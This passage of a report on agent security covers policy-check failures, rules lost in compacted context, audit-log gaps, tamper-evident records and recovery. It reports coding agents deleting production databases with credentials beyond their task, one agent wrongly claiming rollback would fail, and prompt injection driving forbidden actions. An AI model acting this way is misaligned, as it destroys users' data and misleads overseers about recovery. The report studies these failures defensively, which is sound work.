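Microsoft (2026) says the protection it announced in September 2026 stops Cowork, its newer AI agent product, from using labelled sources. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that a further control, estimated for release in January 2027, would also exclude unlabelled files and emails that Purview has already classified as sensitive. Unlabelled files that Purview had not classified, or had misclassified, would presumably still get through, so the plan would protect more files without adopting default deny. A company that wants to go further could give new files a default label such as "Unreviewed" and exclude that label from Copilot.

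If an assistant learns late that an administrator has withdrawn access, the delay exposes data, whereas a late grant only keeps an employee waiting. Microsoft warns that changes to a DLP policy can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. An application can reduce the risk by sending withdrawals immediately and letting new grants wait for the next regular update. Administrators should not tell staff that a new exclusion protects them until it has taken effect.

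Malformed answers are easier to handle, but one line of code can get them wrong:

```
if answer != "deny":   use(document)   # fails open
if answer == "permit": use(document)   # fails closed
```

Both lines behave correctly when the policy engine returns "permit" or "deny". If it returns an empty reply or an error page, the first line uses the document and the second does not. Tests that supply only valid answers will not reveal the difference.

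Partial results call for more judgement. Suppose the sales employee asks for background on Harlow Freight and the assistant can check only four of five sources. An answer that says which four it covers is probably useful. If she asks whether Harlow has *any* unresolved complaints, the missing source could reverse the answer, so the assistant should not reply "no" based on the other four.

### The price of failing closed

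An agent may need dozens of checks for one task, so even a reliable policy service will interrupt a noticeable share of its work. Suppose the service answers 99.9% of calls, a task needs 40 checks, and failures are independent. The share of tasks that meet at least one failure is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9%

If a company runs 1,000 tasks a day, a check would fail in about 39 of them. Failing closed would stop those tasks, while failing open would let them finish with at least one unchecked step each.

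Most of the unchecked steps would have passed the check anyway. If the policy normally refuses 2% of requests, failing open would let through an average of 1,000 × 40 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.8 forbidden steps a day. On these invented figures, failing closed stops about 49 tasks for every forbidden step it prevents. That is worth doing if the forbidden step would reveal the payroll, but not if it would reveal the canteen's supplier list. A company can measure its own refusal rate and choose whether to fail open or closed for each kind of data or action.

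The calculation is valid only if failures are random. An attacker who can overload the policy service, or send it a request it cannot parse, can choose when the check fails. If the system fails open, the attacker can then switch off the control, and the average of 0.8 is of little use.

Failures also tend to cluster. A service that is unavailable for 0.1% of a 30-day month is down for about 43 minutes. If those minutes are consecutive, the outage stops every task that needs a check during them, and quick retries don't help. When failures are scattered instead, a single retry reduces the chance of an unanswered check from one in a thousand to one in a million, and the share of interrupted tasks falls to about 0.004%.

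Reducing the number of calls helps in both situations. If the application checks 40 documents in one request, the task depends on one call and the failure rate returns to 0.1%. The application can also fail closed on a single document and continue with the others, as long as it tells the user that the answer is incomplete.

### Cached decisions, overrides and dangerous refusals

An application can also reuse recent decisions. If it answers 30 of the 40 checks from a cache, only ten depend on the live service, and about 1% of tasks encounter a failure. But a cached permit may remain in use after the access right has ended, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted caching these decisions. A cached refusal is less dangerous because at worst it delays someone who has just gained access.

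Permits for ordinary documents could reasonably last a few minutes, but an agent about to pay an invoice or delete records should get a fresh decision. During an outage, operators may want to extend expired permits until the service returns. This is a limited form of failing open. Users can read only what they could read recently, but someone the company dismissed that morning also keeps their access. Operators need to decide before an outage which data they will accept that risk for.

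In some services, refusing access when a check fails does harm. A doctor may need to know an unconscious patient's allergies while the policy service is offline. An emergency override can let the doctor sign in, give a reason and open one record for a short time, and can notify someone who will review the decision. The override has to work without the failed service, so the records system needs its own way to identify staff. The agent must not be able to invoke the override, because text in a document could cause it to do so when there is no emergency.

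Reviewers should also count how often people use the override. If staff need it every day, the ordinary rules are probably wrong, and the reviews will soon become a formality.

Refusing to act can also be dangerous. For example, a security agent may need to disconnect an infected computer from the network when it cannot reach the policy service. The infection may spread if the agent does nothing, but acting without permission may disconnect a machine that runs hospital equipment. The company has to compare these outcomes for each class of machine in advance. It might authorise the agent to isolate office laptops during an outage, but never clinical systems.

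A refusal does much less harm when users can get the same information another way. If Copilot wrongly excludes an email from Sent Items, its author can open the email in Outlook. The doctor may be able to open the patient's chart in the records system without the assistant. Every refusal by the assistant is more serious if the company has removed the older route or its staff have forgotten how to use it.

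### Rules that disappear from the context

Some controls exist only as text in the context, and the application can remove them when it shortens that context. When a long task exceeds the number of tokens the model can accept at a time, the application drops or summarises older material before the next run. If an early message contained a restriction, the model may choose its next action without having received it.

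*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem using the example of an agent that maintains software. Its instructions forbid deleting release files unless a particular verification succeeds. Comments, logs and tool results then accumulate, and someone asks the agent to finish the clean-up. By then, the rule may have vanished. A summary may also have weakened it to something like "clean up files when appropriate", or kept it intact but attached it to the wrong object. The evidence for this last failure is the weakest. All this can happen without an attack, although an outsider could make it more likely by submitting long comments.

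The space available is smaller than a model's advertised limit suggests:

available space = context limit − fixed instructions, tool descriptions and request − space reserved for the reply

Santos-Grueiro took recorded histories from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, and calculated whether a rule would survive as the history grew. The rule was in a protected part of the context in some trials and in an early message of the ordinary history in others. The table shows the share of cases in which the rule survived, by the size of the history relative to the space left for it.

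| Framework and treatment of the rule | 50% | 75% | 100% | 300% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, protected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, in history with a token limit | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, in history, keeping the start and end | 43% | 26% | 15% | 0% |
| OpenHands, protected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, in history, dropping old messages | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
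| OpenHands, in history, summarising old messages | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Where an application puts a rule therefore matters a great deal once space runs short, but the experiment doesn't show how often that happens. The original histories never took up more than 4.4% of the available space in AutoGen or 11.3% in OpenHands, so Santos-Grueiro had to increase the pressure on space artificially. The OpenHands histories also came from only five recorded conversations.

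Even when rules are protected, there may be too many to fit in the space reserved for them. *Ghost in the Context* proposes checking for this before each run, in a step called a preflight. Code outside the model works out which rules could apply to any action the agent might take, and measures whether the complete set fits. If it doesn't, the model does not run. The application can split the task, find more space, ask a person or block actions with outside effects, but it must not shorten the rules.

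The overload experiment tested this on 48 cases, many with more rules than the space could hold:

| Method | Stopped | Ran with rules missing | Stopped although the applicable rules would have fitted as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable rules, as many as fit | 0 | 25 | – |
| The same, with some extra space | 0 | 20 | – |
| Applicable rules, with preflight | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Every rule, with preflight | 48 | 0 | 23 |
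| ControlCapsule, full form | 31 | 0 | 6 |
| ControlCapsule, compact form | 27 | 0 | 2 |

ControlCapsule, Santos-Grueiro's fuller design, also records where each rule came from and what it governs. This extra detail takes up space, so ControlCapsule stopped a few runs that could have proceeded with the plain rules. Including every rule, relevant or not, stopped all 48 runs. A simpler method, which sends only the applicable rules and checks that they fit, avoided silent omissions without any unnecessary stops. Santos-Grueiro therefore claims no measured advantage for ControlCapsule over the simpler method.

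Even the simple method stopped more than half the cases, because the experiment deliberately overloaded the space. An ordinary application should stop much less often. If a company sees frequent stops, shortening its rules by hand and having someone check the new wording would be better than switching off the preflight.

It is less clear how much harm a missing rule does. In 90 runs with five models, the agents proposed no unsafe actions. They finished 60 tasks safely, refused nine unnecessarily and gave badly formed output in 21. But the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of the 90 runs. Zero unsafe actions in 20 independent trials is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 14%. The tool descriptions also contained hints about what the rules required, so the models still had some guidance.

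In a separate set of runs, agents had to share documents. When the rule was visible, they made no forbidden disclosures in 24 runs and completed 17 tasks safely. When it was not visible, they made four forbidden disclosures and completed nine tasks safely. This gives some reason for concern, but the numbers are small, and Santos-Grueiro treats the runs as supplementary because they did not isolate the effect of a crowded context.

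Many of the rules at risk can be enforced outside the context. A user's instruction to ask before deleting anything can become a setting on the delete tool, which then waits for her approval no matter how much of the conversation the application has discarded. The software agent's rule is harder to move because applying it requires judging whether the verification succeeded. If the build system reports the result in a fixed form, code can read it and refuse the deletion if the verification failed. But if the evidence is a page of test logs, the model may have to interpret them, and then the rule must stay in its context.

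## Audit records: reconstructing what an agent saw and who allowed it

After a fault like the one in Copilot's handling of confidential email, a company checks the audit log to find out which items the assistant read and for whom. In the summer of 2025, a researcher found that Copilot's audit log was incomplete.

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without naming it in the audit log. He was testing a product that depends on the log. According to his account in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he reported the gap immediately, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, though Microsoft had not told him about a fix. On 2 August, Microsoft said it would release the full fix on 17 August and that he could publish on 18 August. Office 365 for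 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a later test in which the records listed the files Copilot had used.

The problem was at least a year old. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, had described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to the heise online article *AI assistant*.

Despite the gap in its logs, Copilot read only files that the signed-in user could open. But an employee about to join a competitor could have gone through customer files with Copilot, and the log would not have shown which ones. A news summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, overstates the gap by describing it as allowing unauthorised access.

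Microsoft told Korman on 14 August that it did not plan to notify customers. It also declined to give the flaw a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, at first saying that customers did not have to install anything. When Korman objected that this was not Microsoft's policy, the company replied that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". Korman concedes that the second reason fits the policy but thinks the policy is wrong. He points to companies that rely on the log to comply with HIPAA, the US law on health data.

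Korman has the better argument. The fix required no action from customers, but it corrected only future records. A company that had cleared an employee because the log showed no access might need to reopen the case, but would not know to unless someone told it.

Similar gaps have appeared elsewhere in Microsoft's products. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in September 2025, four kinds of change to custom agents left no record in the audit log. Someone with editing rights could remove an agent's sign-in requirement and switch off its conversation log without either change being recorded. Microsoft fixed all four gaps by early October, but by November two of the changes were again not being logged reliably. In March 2026, Microsoft said it could not reproduce the problem.

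A customer's own settings can also cause a gap. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that if one subscription lapses, Copilot's records can stop reaching a company's monitoring system, and nothing in the remaining data will show that records are missing.

### A record of one request

Suppose the sales employee asks an agent to summarise Harlow Freight's contract and send the summary to her manager. The agent also tries to read Harlow's invoices, which she may not see. A useful record might contain:

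| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | No. 4471, 3 December 2026, 10:02:14 |
| User | Employee 208, Sales |
| Agent and model | Contract assistant 3.2, with the exact model version |
| Policy version | Access rules, version 57 |
| Items considered | Harlow contract (version 4), Harlow's latest email, Harlow invoices |
| Items refused | Harlow invoices, under rule 12 (Finance only) |
| Context | Hash 9f2c…, with an encrypted copy in a separate store |
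| Tool call | Send message to employee 115, text hash 51be… |
| Approval | Employee 208 at 10:03:02, used once |
| Result | Sent at 10:03:04, message no. 88213 |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text. Changing one character produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same code. An investigator can therefore use the hash to confirm that a stored copy of the context is the one the model received, but not to recreate the context if the copy is gone.

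With this record, a manager can find out who made the request, which rule blocked the invoices, what the model received and where the summary went. An auditor can also repeat the access decision under version 57 of the rules. Without the version number, they might test the decision against a rule that an administrator changed the following day. Models need version numbers for the same reason. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of accountability research, points out that providers update models and standing instructions after release, while the companies using the models change the document stores.

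The list of refused items depends on where the application checks permission. If the database filters during the search, which is the preferred approach in OGX, forbidden passages never appear in the results, so the application has nothing to list. The record should then contain the filter, such as "department equals Sales".

Copilot's audit records have many of these fields. According to Microsoft, they list the user, the agent and model versions, each resource with its sensitivity label, and any policy that blocked access. They can also flag a resource in which Microsoft detected an injection attempt. The prompt and reply appear only as ID numbers.

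These records do not show why the model chose an action. If the agent had sent the summary to an outside address, the stored context would show that Harlow's email contained an instruction to do so, but not that the instruction caused it. Investigators could rerun the model on the stored context 20 times with the email and 20 times without it. If the model used the outside address in 14 runs with the email and in none without it, the email was very probably the cause. This test requires the full context and the original model version, which the provider may have withdrawn. Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute, because its answer is newly generated text and may be wrong.

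The record also can't show whether someone else was using the employee's session, whether the contract had the right label, or what the manager did with the summary.

### Recording each state transfer

A long-running agent may take hundreds of steps between a user's request and a harmful action, so a record of the action alone may not reveal the cause. In November 2026, Shah and Kathrotia, both at Google, proposed recording every transfer of information between parts of an agent's system.

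They call all the code that runs between model calls the harness. It moves information among four stores: the model's context, the full history of the session, long-term memory, and the environment in which the agent acts, such as files or web pages. A state transfer is any such move, including one that rewrites the information on the way. The proposal covers eight kinds:

| Transfer | What happens | Example of a failure |
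|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result enters the context | It contains an attacker's instruction |
| Context assembly | Rules, tool descriptions and memories enter the context | An outdated memory returns |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older messages | The summary omits a restriction |
| Memory write | Text from the session enters long-term memory | The agent stores a false claim |
| Consolidation | Several memories become one | The limits on using a claim disappear |
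| Action | A tool call changes something outside the model | The user did not authorise it |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | One store keeps its later state |
| Delegation | A task passes to another agent | Too much authority passes with it |

Shah and Kathrotia give an example that combines several of these. An agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction. The page is long, so the harness shortens the conversation and loses one of the user's restrictions. The agent also saves some of the page to memory. In a later session it retrieves that memory and takes a forbidden action. A log of tool calls would contain the visit to the page and the forbidden action, but nothing to connect them.

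In the proposal, harness code writes a record at every transfer, with six groups of fields:

1. The kind of transfer, the step, the session, the time and the hash of the previous record.
2. Who or what acted, on whose authority, and how many times the agent has used that approval.
3. The identifier, hash and provenance labels of each piece of information that went in.
4. The same details for each piece that came out, with a pointer to any full text in a separate store.
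5. The checks that ran, their results, and the restrictions then in force.
6. For actions and rollbacks, which saved versions of the files, conversation and memory belong together, and which session on the model's server they belong to.

The third and fourth groups make it possible to trace the forbidden action back to the web page. The action's record lists the memory among its inputs, the record of the memory write lists a passage from the page, and the observation record gives the page's address and its "untrusted" label.

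The count of uses in the second group is needed because an agent may make an approved payment, crash before recording that it succeeded, and make the payment again after restarting. If the system issues a new single-use token for each attempt, both payments look valid. Only a count stored outside the conversation shows that the agent has used one approval twice.

The sixth group includes the server session because more than the text sent to a model may influence its answer. To save time, a model's server can keep the numbers it calculated from earlier text, known as the key-value (KV) cache. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which the harness abandoned a line of work and removed it from the conversation, but the server kept the cache. The leftover numbers changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the cache fixed every case. A hash of the context would not have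 revealed the problem, because the removed text was not in the request.

Shah and Kathrotia expect this fault mainly where a server keeps a session open, and less where it reuses a cache only for identical text. Many commercial providers don't let customers see the cache, so those customers can only record its state as unknown.

### Evidence that ordinary logs miss the cause

Shah and Kathrotia built the recording software and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half of the runs were harmless, and each of the others contained one of six planted faults, such as a lost restriction, a reused approval or a cache that survived a rollback. They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with the standard fields of OpenTelemetry, a widely used system for tracing software.

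| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry fields | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry log had no lasting records of approval, so many privileged actions that users had approved were flagged. The fixed checks missed ten faulty runs, and in each one a summary had lost a restriction through rewording. A model that compared the restriction with the summary caught eight of the ten.

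The researchers also removed groups of fields to see which ones mattered. Without the links between inputs and outputs, they could trace only 48.3% of the faults to the right step. Without the authority and server fields, the figure was 65.0%, and without the checks and restrictions it was 83.3%.

The researchers chose the faults and designed the records to expose them, so these results are less impressive than they look. Several of the faults happened in transfers that the other two logs do not cover, so those logs were bound to miss them. The experiment shows that tool logs lack the information needed to explain such faults, but it does not measure how often the faults occur. The researchers say the method still needs testing with live models in real systems.

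Logs from other projects provide more independent evidence. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran existing agent logs through an automatic monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, and the monitor wrongly flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. In another test, which used logs of failed multi-agent runs, the best of three methods found the step responsible for the failure only 14.2% of the time. That low rate may be partly due to the methods, since a later method that followed dependencies between events did better.

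Even a perfect trace identifies only the technical cause. Shah and Kathrotia distinguish finding that cause from deciding whether the user, the company or a supplier is responsible.

The audit records averaged 524 bytes, so 1,000 transfers produce about half a megabyte, and writing one took a median of 12 to 82 microseconds. Model-based checks take much longer. Agents that work from screenshots need far more storage, which the researchers estimate at hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes per 1,000 transfers if the company keeps every full image.

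### How hash chaining reveals changes

A log is poor evidence if someone can edit it without leaving a trace. Hash chaining makes edits detectable by including each entry's hash in the calculation for the next. If eₙ is the nth entry and H is the hash function, then

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ followed by eₙ)

Here is a chain of three entries, with short invented hashes:

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | New hash |
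|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The code refuses the Harlow invoices | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | An administrator overrides the refusal | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | The agent emails a summary | b940 | 25df |

Suppose the administrator later changes entry 2 to "The agent retries and gets a refusal". The hash of 7c1e and the new text is no longer b940, so a check finds the mismatch. Replacing b940 with the new hash doesn't hide the change, because entry 3's hash was calculated from b940. The administrator would have to recalculate that hash as well, and the chain would then no longer end in 25df.

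The log needs outside protection against someone who can recalculate all its hashes. If an auditor holds a copy of the hash 25df, the altered chain will not match it. The copy also exposes the deletion of entry 3, which would otherwise leave a valid chain of two entries. Shah and Kathrotia's Agent Flight Recorder can publish such hashes on a public ledger. In tests on synthetic data, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries, but it is not designed to protect against an operator who can rewrite the whole store.

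Hash chaining can't reveal an event that the software never recorded. If Copilot's log had been a hash chain in July 2025, each entry would have linked correctly to the next even though file reads were missing.

Finding missing records requires a second source. A company can compare the agent's records with a document store's own log of the files it served. If the store served the agent 41 files and the agent's records list 40, one read is missing. A company that tests its exclusion rules each day with planted emails can also check that every test leaves the expected entry. Datadog Security Labs found the gaps in Copilot Studio in a similar way, by making changes and waiting 24 hours for the records. The test has to be repeated, because logging for two of the events failed again after it was fixed.

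### Who writes the record, and what to do when writing fails

An agent's own account of its work should not be the only record. Even without an attack, that account may be wrong about what the agent read or why it acted, and injected text could cause the agent to leave something out. An agent that can write to the log may also be able to delete entries. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, harness code writes the records to a store that the agent cannot modify. The store must also be separate from anything the harness might roll back, or restoring an earlier state would erase the evidence of what went wrong.

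The model's stated reasons can still be worth keeping if the record marks them as the model's statement. They may give investigators a lead to check against the other fields.

Even when the log is separate from the agent, Shah and Kathrotia leave two attacks unresolved. An attacker may steer the agent onto a route that the harness does not record, or flood the harness with so many events that it loses records.

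Because flooding can make the log unavailable, it is important to decide in advance whether an action may proceed without it. Shah and Kathrotia's software writes the record before it applies the change. If the change came first, a crash between the two steps could leave a sent email with no record. Writing the record first means the log may contain an action that never happened. A company can solve this with two entries, one for the intended action and one for its result. If the result is missing, investigators know to check the recipient's mailbox.

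For payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, the application should normally fail closed, blocking the action until it can write the first entry. Otherwise, anyone able to overload the log could act unrecorded. But failing closed could let the same attacker stop the agent's work altogether. For low-risk reads, the harness could hold entries in a protected local file, send them once the log is available again, and stop if the file fills up. Staff who use an emergency override would need to write the record by hand afterwards.

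### Logs as a privacy risk

A complete log can duplicate a company's most sensitive material. If the agent reads a medical report and the log stores the full context, anyone who can read the log can read the report, even without permission to open the original. File names alone can reveal a planned merger or dismissal.

Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns that putting such content in a general audit log would expose it to administrators and to any attacker who took over an administrator's account. Splunk sells log-analysis software, so it has no obvious interest in discouraging companies from collecting logs. Microsoft keeps the text elsewhere, and Office 365 for IT Pros found Copilot's full replies in compliance records in the user's mailbox.

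Hashes keep text out of the log, but an ordinary hash gives little protection to a value that is easy to guess. There are only 180,001 whole-dollar salaries from $20,000 to $200,000, and a computer can hash them all in about a second and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. They also suggest keeping the text that reviewers need in an encrypted or access-controlled store.

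This arrangement lets a company delete the text without breaking the hash chain, because the chain contains only the text's hash. After the deletion, investigators can still tell which document the agent read, but they may not be able to see the exact passage it received. A company has to weigh that loss against the risk of keeping the text. Long-term memory makes early deletion harder. If an agent saves a fact from a conversation, Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping the relevant part of the conversation for as long as the memory exists, so that someone can trace where the fact came from.

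Detailed logs can also create work in a lawsuit. Office 365 for IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave's concern that the other side could demand every file listed in Copilot's records, including files Copilot opened only briefly during a search. Recording less would reduce that burden, but the company would lose evidence that might clear it or its staff.

### The EU's record-keeping rule

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

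The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Some recent work, including the review by Chaturvedi and colleagues, still gives the earlier date of 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another delay.

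Annex III covers recruitment, managing workers, credit checks and several other areas. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall under it, while one that only summarises customer contracts probably would not. Legal 500 adds that systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities have a separate rule.

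The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use a high-risk system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers have the same duty. Article 12 does not expressly require the full text of prompts or contexts, so a company may be able to delete that text sooner and keep the rest of the record, as long as the rest is enough to trace risks.

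Default retention settings may not meet the six-month minimum. Microsoft keeps its audit logs for non-Microsoft AI applications for 180 days, which is one to four days too short, depending on the time of year. A company that relied on those logs for a high-risk system would have to export them before they expired.

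## Deleted production databases: recovering after a control has failed

An audit record can show how an agent caused damage, but the company still has to repair the damage. Coding agents deleted the live databases of two software-hosting customers, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026. Both recovered their data, but one first spent a Saturday helping car-rental firms rebuild their bookings by hand.

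### Replit, July 2025

Replit's platform lets people build and run applications by giving instructions to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing it when the agent deleted a live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. A "code and action freeze" in effect at the time was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

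Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, which serves real users. The agent's working environment therefore had write access to live data, and the freeze had not removed that access. Fortune does not name the credential the agent used.

The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function would not work. He recovered the data manually anyway, and later said he should have challenged the claim. Anyone in his position should try the platform's own recovery tools first, because the agent may describe them incorrectly.

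Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's *Production databases* now states that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. If live data is damaged in some other way, customers can restore the database to a point in the last 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan, according to Replit's *Data recovery*.

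The agent's changes can still reach the live database when the customer publishes an update, so a column the agent deletes in development is deleted in production too. Replit warns about changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy and waits for approval. It also drops the data in a renamed column unless the customer confirms that the change is a rename. A person now has to approve changes that the agent could previously make unchecked, but this helps only if that person reads the warning.

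### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses, kept its database with the hosting company Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

On Friday 24 April, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. It then deleted the volume, which held the production database, with a single request to Railway that took nine seconds.

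Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway carried out the request immediately, without asking for confirmation. A person who deleted the same volume through the dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind, according to Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane helped customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while renters were arriving to collect their cars. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

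*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes a 27 April message in which Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but he does not specify which copy Railway used. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface and to the backups.

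Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power, but Abdelwahab points out that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, though he admits that the choice wasn't obvious. A project token would have protected PocketOS's other projects. But as Abdelwahab describes them, these tokens don't limit which operations someone can perform within a project, so a token created to manage the live application's domains could probably still have deleted its database. Tokens limited by operation, which Crane demanded, would have prevented that.

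### Limiting the next deletion

The two incidents support four measures, though none would have worked equally well in both.

| Measure | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live systems | Would have prevented the deletion | Already in place, but the token worked across both |
| Narrow tokens | Read-only access would have prevented the deletion | A token for domains only would have prevented it |
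| Delayed deletion | Helps if the agent removes a whole database, but not if it deletes rows | Would have let Crane cancel the deletion |
| Backups the agent's credentials cannot reach | Limit the loss to changes since the last backup | Railway's off-site copies may have filled this role, after three days |

Railway's 48-hour delay is fairly short. Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes. But if an agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon, the delay ends on Sunday afternoon, and a company that discovers the loss on Monday morning is too late. Replit allows seven days for a removed database. A delay doesn't protect the data if the same token can order the final deletion early, so that step needs a separate credential.

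Backups need a separate credential. Help Net Security reports that September 2026 guidance from SANS and AWS recommends immutable backups, which nobody can alter once written, in storage that the agent's credentials cannot reach. A nightly copy with a second provider, under its own login, would have limited PocketOS's loss to about a day of data, whatever happened at Railway. The company would also have needed to restore a copy regularly to check that the backups worked.

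### The order of recovery

To contain the damage, the SANS and AWS guidance recommends acting on four layers at once: revoking the agent's credentials and suspending its sessions, blocking outgoing connections, disabling its tools and freezing its state, and restricting data access while recording more detail. It also recommends circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold.

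A threshold on the number of deletions would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent made only one. The guidance also calls for at least 30 days of data before tuning thresholds based on normal behaviour, and the riskiest agents are running during that time. Containment would still have been urgent, because the token continued to work after the deletion. Abdelwahab warns that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and can make things worse while trying to fix it.

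Investigators need to find out which credential the agent used, what else was done with it and which data changed. Freezing the agent's state preserves its files and context, which a restart may erase. The hosting company's records are better evidence than the apologetic explanations both agents gave when asked, one of which Crane calls a confession.

**Restoring the data.** Restoring into a new database and comparing it with what remains is safer than overwriting the damaged one. PocketOS was using its three-month-old copy when Railway recovered the original, so it presumably had to merge new bookings in one database with old ones in the other. Replit warns that the database and the application's code are restored separately. If only one is rolled back, the code may refer to columns that no longer exist.

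The company can test the repaired control by creating a disposable volume and trying to delete it with the same kind of token, and by the same route, that the agent used. Railway's fix passes if the company can still recover the volume afterwards. A second test should confirm that the agent can still do its ordinary work.

After a deletion, the agent should resume work with less authority than it had before. It could start with read-only access, then get a short-lived token for one project, with a person approving deletions. Railway offers a connection for agents that works roughly like this. The user signs in through a browser and chooses the projects, the agent gets a fixed set of tools, and no token remains on disk.

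### Returning an agent to an earlier state

Smaller mistakes happen far more often than deleted databases, and an agent can recover from some of them by itself, but few designs support this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) examined 435 works on long-running agents and found that only 27 had any way to roll back.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and working files each time the model is about to choose its next action. An agent that gets stuck can pick an earlier checkpoint and write a short note about what went wrong. The software then restores the context and files together, adds the note to the context and lets the agent continue. It does not rerun earlier tool calls, so a message sent before the checkpoint does not go out again.

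In one test, an agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue some image files, six of them deliberately malformed. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. When the agent carried on from there, it could not recreate them exactly. Restarting from the beginning restored the files but lost the repairs, and all 26 further attempts failed. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the catalogue step, kept its repairs and finished the task.

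The researchers built a benchmark of 82 such engineering tasks and used GPT-5.4 to compare the full system with versions that lacked one part:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both but keeps no note | 51.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewinding. If an agent's context is rewound but its files are not, the agent works from an outdated picture of those files, and without a note it may repeat the same mistake. A company that adds an "undo" for only the conversation could therefore make its agent less reliable.

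The researchers also had the agent retry 50 failed runs from the point of failure. It completed 30% of them with AgentRewind and 8% without. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark by other researchers, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Part of the larger gain may come from the new benchmark's checker, which reports which requirement the agent has failed. Few companies have such a checker for everyday work.

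*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a similar method that first checks whether rolling back could help. Restoring old files will not correct an agent's misunderstanding of evidence it already has.

Keeping a note is riskier after an attack. If an injected instruction caused the failure, the agent may copy that instruction into the note, and the software would then add it to the clean context. Discarding the note or having a person write it would be safer after a suspected injection. Shah and Kathrotia add that a rollback must remove memories the agent saved during the abandoned work, and mark that part of the session history so that the agent cannot reload it.

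AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It could not have brought back PocketOS's volume, because the deletion happened on Railway's servers. When an agent acts in other companies' systems, it needs a way to compensate for its actions and to retry them without duplicating their effects.

### Compensating for actions that cannot be undone

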